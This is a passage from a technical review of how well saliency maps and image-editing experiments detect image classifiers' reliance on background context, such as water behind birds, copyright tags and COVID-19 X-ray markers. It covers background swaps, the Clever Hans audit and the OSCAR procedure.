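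Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) used a second classifier, instead of a human reader, to interpret the maps in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. For each cue, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 clean networks, all on simple computer-generated shapes. They trained the second classifier to tell the two kinds apart using maps from 70 networks of each kind, then tested it on maps from the other 30 of each kind. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. With Integrated Gradients maps, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on dSprites, a set of flat shapes, and 99% to 100% of the time on 3dshapes, a set of three-dimensional scenes.

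On 3dshapes, it was at least 98% accurate even on images without the cue from a class that never appeared with it. The researchers saw nothing in these maps that would help a person, so the maps must have contained information about the cue that did not show up as a highlight, perhaps in their overall scale or texture.

An auditor can't easily use this information. The researchers trained the second classifier on 140 networks whose status they knew, all with the same architecture, dataset and cue. Someone who could build such a collection for a real classifier would already have a good idea of the cue. The shapes are also much simpler than photographs.

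Cardozo and colleagues also found a problem with the measures of Adebayo and colleagues. Maps made of pure noise scored 0.97 for detection and 1.00 for both cause for concern and false alarms. The constants in SSIM, which make two blank maps score 1, may also be responsible here. With the common choice $C_2 = 0.0009$ for values between 0 and 1, two unrelated maps with equal means and variances of $10^{-6}$ have a similarity of about 0.998. Adebayo and colleagues report values below 0.005 for unrelated images, so their results may not have this problem. Still, anyone who uses these measures should first score noise maps on the same scale.

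### Why the verdicts differ

The experiments asked the maps to meet very different standards.

| Study | Standard for the maps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Nearly all saliency lies where the cue can appear | No method met it consistently |
| Adebayo and colleagues | Maps separate reliant from clean networks, and people reject the reliant ones | Partly met for visible cues, not for blur or unknown cues |
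| Clark and colleagues | Saliency on a watermark depends on its role in training | Hardly met by any of five methods |
| Sun and colleagues | The cue is among the most salient pixels of images whose label it changes | Met best by SHAP and Attri-Net |
| Cardozo and colleagues | A trained classifier can tell reliant from clean networks by their maps | Met, almost perfectly on one dataset |

Sun and colleagues did not penalise saliency outside the cue. A map that highlighted 10% of the pixels, covering a tag and its surroundings, could get a full score, while Zhou and colleagues would count everything highlighted outside the cue against it. Sun and colleagues also selected images on which the cue had a large effect. In a real audit, the auditor doesn't know which images these are and has to remove the cue to find them, which already reveals the context effect.

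The name SHAP also covers different procedures. Zhou and colleagues used a gradient-based version that scores individual pixels, as did Clark and colleagues. Sun and colleagues used one that hides whole regions and reruns the network. When one of those regions coincides with the tag, this version comes close to measuring the context effect itself. Adebayo and colleagues tested no version of SHAP, so their negative results don't contradict Sun and colleagues' recommendation of it.

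The favourable results concern whether a map shows a trace of the cue when the network relies on it, while the unfavourable ones mostly concern whether a viewer can infer reliance from a highlight. These results are compatible. If a method highlights a tag in 95% of networks that rely on it and 90% of networks that don't, it rarely misses reliance, but a highlight barely changes the odds that the network relies on the tag.

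### Networks that combine several features

All the experiments so far involve one cue at a time. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, tested networks that follow more complicated rules. Their images contain up to three white objects on a black background: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. The researchers generated every combination the rule allowed and checked that the network labeled each one correctly.

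Under simple rules, where the label depended on one object, such as the large box, most of the ten methods placed more than half of the saliency on that object on average. The gradient, SmoothGrad, deconvolution and guided backpropagation did not. All methods got worse as more irrelevant objects appeared in the image. Under complex rules, every method did worse, and the maps often favoured irrelevant objects. Integrated Gradients, one of the best methods in the simple tests, highlighted essentially every object regardless of the rule.

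One of the complex rules uses the large box if the small box is present, and otherwise uses the letter. If $s$, $b$ and $t$ are 1 when the small box, the large box and the letter B are present, and a missing letter counts as an A, a network could compute

$$f(s, b, t) = sb + (1 - s)t$$

With all three present, Kim and colleagues count the two boxes as relevant and the letter as irrelevant, and removing the letter indeed leaves the score at 1. But Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives

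$$IG_s = \int_0^1 (\alpha - \alpha)\,d\alpha = 0, \qquad IG_b = \int_0^1 \alpha\,d\alpha = \tfrac12, \qquad IG_t = \int_0^1 (1 - \alpha)\,d\alpha = \tfrac12$$

The exact Shapley values are the same, so a better approximation would still put half of the saliency on the letter, which has no effect in this image. The letter gets its saliency from partly faded images, in which the small box is too faint to switch it off. The water in the earlier classifier $\min(1, b + w)$ got its saliency in the same way.

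### Networks with hand-set weights

Even a perfectly accurate network may use only part of a planted cue. In one *AttributionLab* test (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), a trained network reached 100% accuracy by using the objects near the edge of the image and ignoring those in the centre, although the researchers had designed both as cues. This is a problem for measures that require saliency on every pixel of the cue, like that of Sun and colleagues, but less so for the measure used by Zhou and colleagues, which requires only that the saliency stays within the cue's region.

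Zhang and colleagues avoided the uncertainty by setting the weights of a convolutional network by hand. The network counts the pixels of certain colours and chooses the most common one, so every coloured pixel matters equally. A saliency method passed if its $F_1$ score, which combines precision and recall, was at least 0.5. Integrated Gradients and occlusion passed when the baseline was the image's true background colour, (20, 20, 20), but failed when it was black, (0, 0, 0), which looks almost identical. LIME passed or failed depending on the software that divided the image into regions. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP based on DeepLIFT, located the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign.

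An auditor can change the settings that cause these failures, but only the network's designer knew enough to choose the right ones. In a photograph of a duck on a pond, no single colour represents the absence of a duck. The hand-built network also differs from trained networks, so methods that passed on it may not pass on them.

### From planted cues to natural backgrounds

A pond differs from a watermark in almost every respect that affected these results. It is large and has no fixed shape or position. It predicts the label imperfectly, and the network usually combines it with evidence from the bird. The experiments with blur, complex rules and partly predictive labels are closer to this case, and the maps did worse in them. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, the worst-case scores of all methods were far below the pass mark, even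 for simple rules. They regard their results on simulated images as roughly an optimistic upper bound for results on real images.

That seems reasonable for detection, but the false-alarm rate could be higher or lower for natural backgrounds than for planted cues. Many saliency methods highlight sharp edges, such as those of tags and watermarks, whether or not the network relies on them. These methods may highlight calm water less than a watermark, and reeds or ripples just as much. A false-alarm rate measured with hospital tags therefore doesn't apply to ponds.

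Hinns and Martens provide some favourable evidence on natural context in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025). They divide each image into named segments, such as "person" or "water", calculate each segment's average saliency per pixel, and combine the results over many images. In a test with horses and zebras, they planted watermarks in random corners of the zebra images. The watermark ranked first in the combined table, with an average of 0.0135 compared with 0.0051 for the mane. The method exposed the network's reliance on the watermark even when that reliance had little effect on accuracy.

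They also used photographs of six activities that each appear mostly in one setting in the training data, such as climbing on rock walls or diving under water. They compared a network trained on these photographs with one whose training data also included other settings. For the three activities they show, climbing, diving and fishing, the second network gave more saliency to the person and generally less to segments such as rock and water. Comparing the two networks showed that the maps changed in the expected direction for natural backgrounds, which a single set of maps could not show. But the researchers inferred the difference in reliance from the training data, and they changed the data augmentation as well as the settings, so the size of the change in the maps is hard to interpret.

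Averaging over images doesn't by itself prevent false alarms. If a method highlights every watermark, the average map will too. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes a procedure for explicitly comparing networks. It divides all images into the same blocks, ranks the blocks by saliency, and uses permutation tests to compare the rankings of three networks over a whole dataset. Fixed blocks work better for a cue that stays in one place, such as a tag in a corner, than for one whose position varies between photographs, such as a pond.

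### Rehearsing on networks with known reliance

Zhou and colleagues recommend a dry run: before analysing the real classifier, developers should train networks that are guaranteed to use certain features and check that the planned saliency method highlights them. The results of Adebayo and colleagues and Clark and colleagues show that the rehearsal also needs networks that don't rely on the cue. For the bird classifier, an auditor could proceed as follows:

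1. Choose a cue that resembles the suspected context in size, contrast and position. To imitate a pond, paste birds onto different backgrounds instead of adding a watermark.
2. Train several networks of the same architecture on images where the background predicts the label, and several on images where each background is equally common in both classes.
3. Change the backgrounds of test images to confirm which networks rely on them.
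4. Compute the context share for both groups with the method, settings and images planned for the audit.
5. Set a threshold on half of the networks, then count how many of the others exceed it in each group.

A network may react to a background simply because it was not in its training data, so the balanced backgrounds in the second step matter.

The auditor can also vary the strength of the reliance. *Hide and Seek* (2026) describes networks trained with a coloured block in 0% to 100% of each class's images, in steps of ten percentage points. As a network relies more on the block, its accuracy on images without the block falls, and the attribution to the images' real content should fall too. For one concept-based explanation method, tested on a dataset of faces, this attribution instead tended to rise as accuracy fell (correlation −0.84). The method fits a simpler model to the classifier,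 and that model's weights became extremely large when the classifier's accuracy on images without the block collapsed. A test with only one reliant and one clean network might have missed these erratic scores at the extreme.

A rehearsal can provide estimates of the rates that were invented for the earlier calculation about two agreeing maps. Suppose that, on the networks kept for the last step, the map exceeds the threshold for 18 of 20 reliant networks and 4 of 20 clean ones. These rates match the invented ones, under which one positive map raised the probability of context reliance from 10% to 33%. But with only 20 clean networks, the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate runs from about 8% to 42%. The probability of reliance after one positive map would be 56% at the low end of that interval and 19% at the high end. Narrowing this range requires more clean networks, not more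 maps from the same 20. The estimate also assumes that the pasted backgrounds affect the maps as real ones do, which the auditor can't confirm from the rehearsal alone.

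## Experiments that change the context and measure the output

Trial runs on other networks give the auditor only a probability that the bird classifier relies on water. To measure the water's effect directly, the auditor can edit the water in real photographs and see how the classifier's output changes.

The meaning of the result depends on the edit. Swapping the pond for a meadow tests whether the kind of place matters. Blurring removes detail but leaves colour and layout, while noise makes the scene harder to recognise without removing it. Inpainting, in which software fills a region to match its surroundings, can remove a single item such as the reeds. Recording both the score and the label helps, because the score can change a lot while the label stays the same.

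### Swapping the background

The best-known swap experiment is by Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*. They grouped ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as bird, dog and insect, with 450 test images per class. They cut out each object with a segmentation algorithm and pasted it onto the background of another photograph. In the Mixed-Same set, the new background came from the same class as the object, and in the Mixed-Rand set from a random class. The background gap is the difference in accuracy:

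$$\text{BG-gap} = \text{accuracy}_{same} - \text{accuracy}_{random}$$

The table compares two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on all of ImageNet and one only on images of the nine classes.

| Test images | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Mixed-Same | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Mixed-Rand | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background gap | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
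| Background only | 17.8% | 43.6% |

Without the Mixed-Same set, these networks would look almost equally reliant on backgrounds, because their accuracy falls by 19.9 and 20.7 points between the original photographs and random backgrounds. But the first network loses 13.9 of those points even when the background still suggests the right class, so most of its loss probably comes from rough edges and other effects of cutting and pasting. The gap in accuracy between the Mixed-Same and random-background sets may still miss some real reliance on backgrounds. "Bird" is a single class here, so a duck in the Mixed-Same set can be pasted into a woodland scene, and any accuracy lost because the water is missing doesn't count towards the gap.

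Across the networks tested, the gap was 6 to 14 points after training on ImageNet and 13 to 22 points after training on the nine classes. More accurate networks were better at classifying images from the background alone, but were less easily misled by a wrong background.

For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made the classifier predict the background's class. This is the worst case in a search over many backgrounds. They also report that a standard network needed the background to classify about 35% of images correctly. That figure counts images the network got right originally but wrong on a random background, so it includes errors caused by the pasting itself.

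### Adding noise to one region

Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, left the scene in place and added random noise to either the object or the background. Their dataset, RIVAL10, has about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, with hand-drawn outlines. They used seven noise levels and repeated each test ten times on about 5,000 test images. If $a_{fg}$ is the accuracy with noise on the object, $a_{bg}$ the accuracy with noise on the background and $\bar a$ their average, the relative foreground sensitivity is

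$$\mathrm{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg} - a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\ 1 - \bar a)}$$

Relative foreground sensitivity (RFS) is the accuracy under background noise minus the accuracy under object noise, divided by the largest difference possible for the average of the two. If accuracy is 80% under background noise and 60% under object noise, the average is 70%, the largest possible difference is 0.6, and RFS is 0.2/0.6, or 0.33. A negative RFS means that background noise lowers accuracy more than object noise does.

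All the networks exceeded 90% accuracy on clean images, but their sensitivities differed widely. Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest RFS, well below that of ordinary ResNets. When classifying ships, several networks were often more sensitive to background noise than to object noise. RFS is relative and does not measure the size of the context effect, so a network can have a high RFS and still lose a lot of accuracy when the background changes. Noise is also unusual in a background, so part of the loss may reflect a general weakness to noise.

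### Measurements on newer classifiers

Recent classifiers still respond to backgrounds. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet scenes by human-supervised inpainting and replaced them with objects from classes that ranged from closely related to very different. Accuracy was 9 to 19 percentage points lower for the least similar pairings than for the most similar. The drop remained for every model after they controlled for the object's position and size, and in a separate sample of 30,000 composites they also controlled for visible seams.

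In the same study, placing objects on black, white or noise backgrounds lowered accuracy by about 12 to 16 points. Six representative models identified the missing object from the inpainted background alone in 13.3% of cases on average, compared with 0.1% by chance among 1,000 classes. For a minority of backgrounds, more often human surroundings than nature scenes, accuracy rose rather than fell as the object became less related to the scene. The decline also depends on how similarity is defined. Bersch and colleagues based it on the weights that trained classifiers use for each class, and distances from a dictionary-like taxonomy gave a different curve.

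Replacing an image's background with another of the same type can change a classifier's output more than half as much as replacing it with a different type. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) reports tests of vision-language networks on 23,176 composites of birds on land and water. Each bird kept its position and size while its background changed either to the other type or to another scene of the same type. Changing the type moved the predicted class's lead 1.67, 1.56 and 1.39 times as much as a same-type change in three networks. An auditor who tries only one new background therefore can't tell how much of the change is due to its type and how much to that particular scene.

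More training data doesn't reliably reduce reliance on context. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) reports that DINOv2, a transformer trained on a large unlabeled image collection, had a larger background gap than standard networks trained only on ImageNet. A network designed to mask out irrelevant regions before classifying had the smallest gap, 2.4 points. An auditor also can't assume that a result for one model applies to a related one. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) reports that the same classes tended to lose accuracy across versions of CLIP, but one class lost 80% of its accuracy in one version and 20% in another.

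### Whether saliency predicts the context effect

Few studies measure both saliency and a context effect on the same classifiers. Moayeri and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They computed Grad-CAM maps for the networks in their noise experiment and measured the overlap (IoU) between the salient area and the object. Average overlap was similar across networks, although their relative foreground sensitivity (RFS) differed widely. The adversarially trained ResNets had high overlap but were the least sensitive to the object relative to the background, so an auditor who chose a network by its maps could easily have picked one of them.

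Overlap varied much more between classes than between networks, so the maps were more informative about classes. In the photographs with the least saliency on the object relative to the background, the maps highlighted water around ships, and twigs and branches around birds. Ships also had low foreground sensitivity, so the two kinds of evidence agreed for that class. Object size could explain part of the agreement, since a small object tends to have a low IoU under a coarse map whichever parts of the image the network uses.

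This comparison used one saliency method and averages over many photographs, so it doesn't show how well the context share of one image predicts the context effect on that image. Other evidence is more indirect:

- Xiao and colleagues trained a network on random backgrounds, which nearly eliminated its background gap. Its saliency maps highlighted more of the object than those of an ordinary network, but they show this for only two photographs.
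- *Hide and Seek* reports correlations of 0.85 and 0.82, on two datasets, between the attribution to real content and the accuracy gap across networks with different degrees of reliance on a planted cue. The attributions were to concepts and not to pixels.
- *FlyHack* (2026) compares attribution scores with the measured effects of replacing single connections in a model of a fly's visual system. The scores ranked the important connections highly under several baselines, but their sizes were meaningful only for the replacement that matched the baseline.

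The last result suggests that an auditor comparing Integrated Gradients with a background swap should use the swapped photograph as the baseline. Even then, the method can get the effect wrong, as the toy classifiers with identical maps showed.

Bersch and colleagues found another way that a map can look sensible when the label is wrong. In some composites that a vision transformer misclassified, many individual patches still indicated the correct object. A map of the evidence in each patch would highlight that object, even though the network did not use that evidence in its final prediction.

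For natural backgrounds, there is little evidence that saliency predicts the size of a context effect, and the closest comparison between networks showed hardly any relationship between the two.

### Edits that act as cues

An edited image can mislead as well, because the classifier responds to everything the edit changes. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, gives a clear example. In classifiers that average their last grid before a linear layer, such as ResNets, applying that layer to each cell separately gives a score $Z_{c,i}$ for class $c$ at cell $i$, and the class score is exactly the average:

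$$S_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_{c,i}$$

In a photograph of a garden spider, a ResNet-50 labelled the cells on the web "spider web". When Karjauv covered the spider with a mask, some of these cells changed to "garden spider". The mask itself seems to have caused the switch, rather than the network using the web as a substitute for the hidden spider. When Karjauv removed the spider with a generative image model instead, the network labelled the web cells "spider web" again. Adding the same mask to this spider-free image again changed some labels to "garden spider", and changing the mask's colour made no difference. Nobody knows why the mask has this effect, and the test covers only one photograph.

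The same problem could affect larger counts. In 33.3% of photographs of jacamars, a family of tropical birds, the ResNet-50 assigned the correct class to at least one background cell. This rose to 71.8% when the bird was masked. The model may associate the foliage with jacamars, but the spider example shows that the mask could also have caused the increase.

The outline of an edited region can reveal the label. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on images of objects against black backgrounds and tested it on images in which strips of background covered the object's bounding box. The network classified about 23% of these images correctly, compared with 11% by chance, probably because the size of the covered box indicated the kind of object.

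Generative editing avoids obvious masks but can change more than the auditor intended. Xiao and colleagues rejected learned inpainting because, after an insect is removed from a flower, the software might fill the gap with another insect. In *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025), an instruction to darken or brighten the background behind a cat or dog sometimes changed the animal completely, in which case any resulting change in the score is not a context effect.

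The best control depends on the edit. For a mask, the auditor can apply it to an image where the object is already absent, as Karjauv did. For a background swap, the auditor can paste the duck onto several other ponds and several meadows, then compare the two sets of changes in output. Both controls use the same kind of edit without the change the auditor wants to study.

### Deletion, insertion and retraining

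Researchers also use edits to evaluate saliency maps. In a deletion test, they remove pixels from most to least salient and record how quickly the classifier's score falls. In an insertion test, they add the pixels in the same order to a blank image and record how quickly the score rises. They usually summarize each test by the area under the score curve, where a smaller area is better for deletion and a larger area is better for insertion.

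Deletion and insertion measure different effects. Suppose the map ranks the whole pond first. The first deletion step then changes the score by the context effect, and the first insertion step changes it by the effect of the pond without the duck. For the earlier classifier in which either feature is enough, these changes are 0 and 1 respectively. Both results are correct, because the pond is sufficient on its own but unnecessary when the duck is present.

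Rankings of saliency methods can reverse between deletion and insertion tests. Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, applied both tests to a vision-language model that writes captions, and rescaled its log-likelihood using the blank and original images as reference points. After deletion of 30% of the pixels, where lower scores are better, attention rollout scored 58.5 and another method, TAM, scored 73.3. After insertion of 30%, where higher scores are better, TAM scored 45.2 and attention rollout 38.4. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, likewise cite a benchmark whose measures of map quality partly contradicted one another. They recommend checking whether a measure ranks the methods consistently across images before using it to choose one.

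Both tests assume that the classifier's response to a half-erased photograph is evidence of how it classifies the whole one. They also use only the ranking of pixels by saliency, so they can't validate a context share. For example, if a map has one duck pixel with saliency 3 and one pond pixel with saliency 1, the context share is 25%. Squaring the saliencies reduces the share to 10% but leaves the ranking and both curves unchanged.

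Hooker and colleagues designed the remove-and-retrain test (ROAR) to avoid the problem of unfamiliar images. They remove the most salient pixels from every training and test image, train a new network on the modified images, and measure its accuracy. If accuracy falls no further than after random removal, they conclude that the map did not identify the informative pixels. Most gradient-based methods did no better than random, according to Bhalla and colleagues' summary of the result.

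The remove-and-retrain test assumes that the retrained network can't recover the removed information from the remaining pixels or from the shape of the removed area. Suppose the original classifier uses only the bird, but water predicts the label equally well in the training data. A correct map highlights the bird. When the bird is removed, the retrained network learns to use the water and remains accurate, so the correct map fails the test. The retrained network's accuracy shows what information the edited images still contain, but the auditor needs to know what the original network uses.

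Networks that Xiao and colleagues trained on backgrounds alone reached about 40% to 50% accuracy on ordinary photographs, compared with 11% by chance. This shows that backgrounds contain information about the label, but only the separate swap experiment showed that networks trained on complete photographs use it.

### Cues that spread inside the network

An edit can also come too late to stop a classifier from using a cue. According to the subtitle of Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, image classifiers keep using visual cues after they are removed. Wang and Lu remove the cue inside the network, after the early layers have processed it. If the auditor instead removes the pond from the photograph before running the classifier, the network cannot use it.

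Wang and Lu ran each classifier on an original image and on a matched image without the cue. For the bird photographs, the cue was the land or water background. At each layer in turn, they took the internal values at the cue's location from the second run, inserted them into the first, and let the network finish. If $x^{\setminus q}$ is the image without cue $q$ and $S_c^{(l)}$ is the class score after the replacement at layer $l$, the withdrawability is

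$$W_l = \frac{S_c(x) - S_c^{(l)}}{S_c(x) - S_c(x^{\setminus q})}$$

Suppose removing the pond from the photograph lowers the waterbird score from 10 to 6. If the replacement at an early layer lowers the score from 10 to 6.4, $W_l$ is 0.9, so most of the effect still depends on the pond's location at that layer. If the same replacement near the output lowers the score only to 9.6, $W_l$ is 0.1.

They also measured locality, the share of the difference between the two runs that lies at the cue's original location. They tested a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, each on birds and on cars with planted context. Across these tests, locality fell before withdrawability in 80% to 89% of the image–cue pairs. In 86% to 93% of pairs, withdrawability dropped below a threshold and stayed there for several layers, typically starting 57% to 66% of the way through the network.

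Some of this loss is inevitable in a common type of transformer, whose final layer uses only a class token that collects information from the image patches. Wang and Lu's replacement doesn't change that token directly, so a replacement made after the token last receives information from the patches can't affect the output. How early the loss occurs is more informative.

Gradient and Integrated Gradients maps refer to the pixels of the photograph, so a cue's original pixels are still a valid place to look for it after its information spreads through the network. Grad-CAM uses a grid of features from a late layer, where a cell over the duck may contain information from the water. Suppose the duck's cell holds $o + c$, where $o$ comes from the duck and $c$ from the pond, the pond's cell holds 0, and the score is the sum of the two cells. With $o = c = 1$, Grad-CAM assigns everything to the duck,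 a context share of 0%, but removing the pond from the photograph lowers the score from 2 to 1.

Information also travels from the object to the background. In two networks with attention layers, Karjauv found the correct class in at least one background cell in about 90% of photographs. Masking the object reduced this to 36% and 38%. For a ResNet-50, the figure fell only from 34.5% to 28.7%. The masks may have influenced these results, but much of the background evidence in the attention-based networks evidently depended on the object. *Object Context Leaves a Halo* (2026) reports a related pattern in the middle layers of DINOv2, where representations of background patches were less stable close to an object than far from it. High saliency around a duck in such a network may therefore reflect information about the duck.

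### Costs, and what a map still adds

Measuring context reliance directly often takes less computing than making saliency maps. Testing 500 photographs with 20 replacement backgrounds each takes 10,500 runs of the classifier, including the originals. Integrated Gradients with 100 steps takes 50,000 forward and backward passes for the same photographs. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM need less computing, but all three methods require access to the network's internals, while swapping backgrounds requires only its outputs.

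Both approaches need outlines if the auditor wants a context share. Moayeri and colleagues paid ten cents per outline, so outlining the birds in 1,000 photographs would cost about $100 at that rate, plus the cost of checking the work. The extra work in a swap is mostly finding suitable backgrounds and rejecting bad composites. Xiao and colleagues inspected their test images by hand to catch bad composites.

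Some contexts are hard to replace. An auditor can paint over a hospital tag on an X-ray but can't easily put one patient's diseased lung into another patient's chest. A saliency map can be computed even when the context is hard to replace, but it doesn't measure how much the context affects the classifier's output.

If swapping the whole background changes the output, saliency maps can suggest which part to edit next to find the source of the effect. Sorting photographs by their maps, as Moayeri and colleagues did, is a quick way to find candidates. Experiments should also make the same edits to a random sample of other regions, because a map can fail to highlight a cue that the classifier uses.

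A map can also help screen a large collection, but only after a trial on the classifier being audited. The auditor could measure both the context share and the context effect on a few hundred randomly chosen photographs. If photographs with high shares also tend to have large effects, the auditor can reasonably use the share to choose which of the remaining photographs to edit first. If the two are unrelated, choosing at random is just as effective and takes less work.

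## Audits of real classifiers and people reading the maps

In the best-known audits of real classifiers, the auditors used a saliency map to decide where to look, then changed the images to test whether the classifier relied on what was there. Later accounts often leave out this test.

### A copyright tag and a strip of sky

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs in 20 classes. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises local textures in fixed parts of the image and feeds the summary to a linear model. Their average precision on horses was similar, at 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier. But in one photograph, the network's LRP map highlighted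 the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, which researchers had not noticed in years of using the benchmark.

The researchers then removed the tag from a photograph of a horse, and the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added the tag to a photograph of a sports car on a meadow, it labelled the car "horse". Removing the tag hardly changed the neural network's output, so the editing probably hadn't damaged the picture. Across the test set, the Fisher vector classifier also recognised a considerably larger share of the horses in photographs with the tag than in those without it. The edits are essential to this finding because LRP can highlight a watermark whether or not it helped to predict the label, as Clark and colleagues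 later showed.

The same classifier's maps for boats are closer to the example of the duck on the pond. They highlighted the water at the bottom of the image and often gave the boats negative scores. As a check, the researchers describe a photograph of a shipwreck on land, which the classifier labelled "aeroplane". One photograph is weak evidence, and a wreck differs from other boats in more than its background. The classifier plausibly relies on water, but the researchers did not confirm this as thoroughly as its reliance on the tag.

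People often credit the discovery of the tag to clustering, but Lapuschkin and colleagues had already found it by looking at individual maps. Their clustering method, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), found it again. It works as follows:

1. Compute an LRP map for every image of a class and shrink it, here to 20 × 20 cells.
2. Link each map to the maps most similar to it. Let $W_{ij}$ be 1 if maps $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 otherwise.
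3. Compute the eigenvalues of $L = D - W$, where the diagonal matrix $D$ holds each map's number of links. The number of zero eigenvalues is the number of completely separate groups. A few eigenvalues near zero, followed by a jump, suggest groups with few links between them.
4. Inspect the images in each group.

The researchers used a rescaled version of $L$. For horses, the method found four groups: horses with riders, hurdles and other riding equipment, tags in upright photographs, and tags in wide photographs.

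SpRAy's own discovery was a group of aeroplane photographs for which the neural network's maps highlighted the top and bottom borders. The network needed square images, so the software had filled the missing strips by repeating the edge pixels, which in aeroplane photographs were mostly plain blue sky. Every other way the researchers tried of making the images square lowered the average aeroplane score of aeroplane photographs, and filling the strips with random noise lowered it most. Adding strips of plain sky blue to photographs of other things raised their aeroplane score.

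An average context share could easily have missed this cue. Lapuschkin and colleagues also computed a ratio much like the area-corrected $r$, dividing the average positive saliency outside the object's bounding box by the average inside it. This ratio was low for the network's aeroplane maps, although changing the borders affected the output. The researchers had also inspected maps from all 20 classes by hand without noticing the borders.

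### COVID-19 detectors

There was reason to suspect the COVID-19 detectors before anyone looked at a saliency map. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way as several published detectors. The 408 positive X-rays came from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 negative ones came from a single American hospital, so any systematic difference between the sources predicted the label. On X-rays from Spain, the networks lost about half their predictive performance. Performance was no better with simpler models, or when the test counted patients as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease.

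The researchers used saliency maps to find out which differences mattered. Their method, Expected Gradients, is Integrated Gradients averaged over many baselines $x'$:

$$\phi_i(x) = \mathbb E_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

Here $\alpha$ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the baselines were COVID-negative training images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the image edges, the diaphragm and the laterality markers, which are letters that show the patient's left or right side.

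DeGrave and colleagues also trained a generative network to turn negative X-rays into positive-looking ones and vice versa. It changed the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but often changed the markers and borders too. These changes show how the two sets of images differ, but a classifier may not use those differences. The classifiers reliably changed their predictions on the converted images, but the conversion altered many features at once, so this result doesn't show which ones the classifiers used.

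The most specific evidence came from smaller edits. The researchers swapped the laterality markers of a positive and a negative X-ray and compared the effect with swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size. They also moved the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top corners, where shoulders tended to appear in positive X-rays.

| Edit | Change in log odds of COVID-19 | Random patches with a larger effect |
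|---|---|---|
| Marker from the negative image put on the positive one | −5.63 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Marker from the positive image put on the negative one | +13.85 | 4 of 1,000 |
| Shoulders moved to the top corners | +6.57 | 4 of 1,000 |

The counts in the last column follow from the reported p-values. A rise of 13.85 in the log-odds multiplies the odds by about a million. The random patches are a good control because they show how much pasting in general changes the network's output. But the p-values apply to particular X-rays, so they don't measure how much of the networks' overall accuracy came from markers or shoulders.

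Testing at another hospital is not enough to rule out such cues. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals. A detector that used either cue could keep some of its accuracy there without detecting the disease.

Some cues, such as sharpness, have no location for a map to highlight. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that each test a dataset for one kind of cue. If a classifier designed to respond to sharpness can separate positive from negative X-rays, sharpness predicts the label. The tests found sharpness and contrast cues in COVIDx, an early public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, but not in three other datasets. These tests cover only the data, so an auditor would still have to change an image's sharpness to learn whether a given COVID-19 detector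 uses it.

### Comparing whole datasets with OSCAR

Nobody can inspect thousands of maps by eye and remember what they had in common. OSCAR, the procedure in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, from December 2025, replaces this inspection with a statistical test. It needs three networks. For the bird classifier they would be:

- the test model, which is the classifier under audit
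- a baseline model, which also sorts birds but learned from photographs in which the background doesn't predict the label
- an attribute model, which learned from the same balanced photographs to tell land backgrounds from water backgrounds.

If the test model relies on the background, its maps should resemble the attribute model's more than the baseline model can explain. The algorithm has six steps:

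1. Compute a saliency map of every test image for each of the three networks.
2. Divide the images into the same blocks and average the saliency in each block.
3. Rank the blocks within each image, from most to least salient.
4. Take each block's median rank over all images. This gives one rank profile per network: $R^{test}$, $R^{base}$ and $R^{attr}$.
5. Predict $R^{test}$ and $R^{attr}$ from $R^{base}$ by linear regression, and correlate what is left over. The result is a partial correlation.
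6. Shuffle the blocks 10,000 times to get a p-value, and resample the images 10,000 times to get a confidence interval.

The fifth step matters because all three networks may highlight the centre of the photograph, where most birds are. If $r_{ta}$, $r_{tb}$ and $r_{ab}$ are the ordinary correlations between the profiles, the partial correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{r_{ta} - r_{tb}\, r_{ab}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{tb}^2)(1 - r_{ab}^2)}}$$

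Suppose the test and attribute models correlate at 0.8, and each correlates with the baseline model at 0.9. The partial correlation between the test and attribute models, controlling for the baseline, is then −0.05, so their apparent agreement came only from what both share with the baseline.

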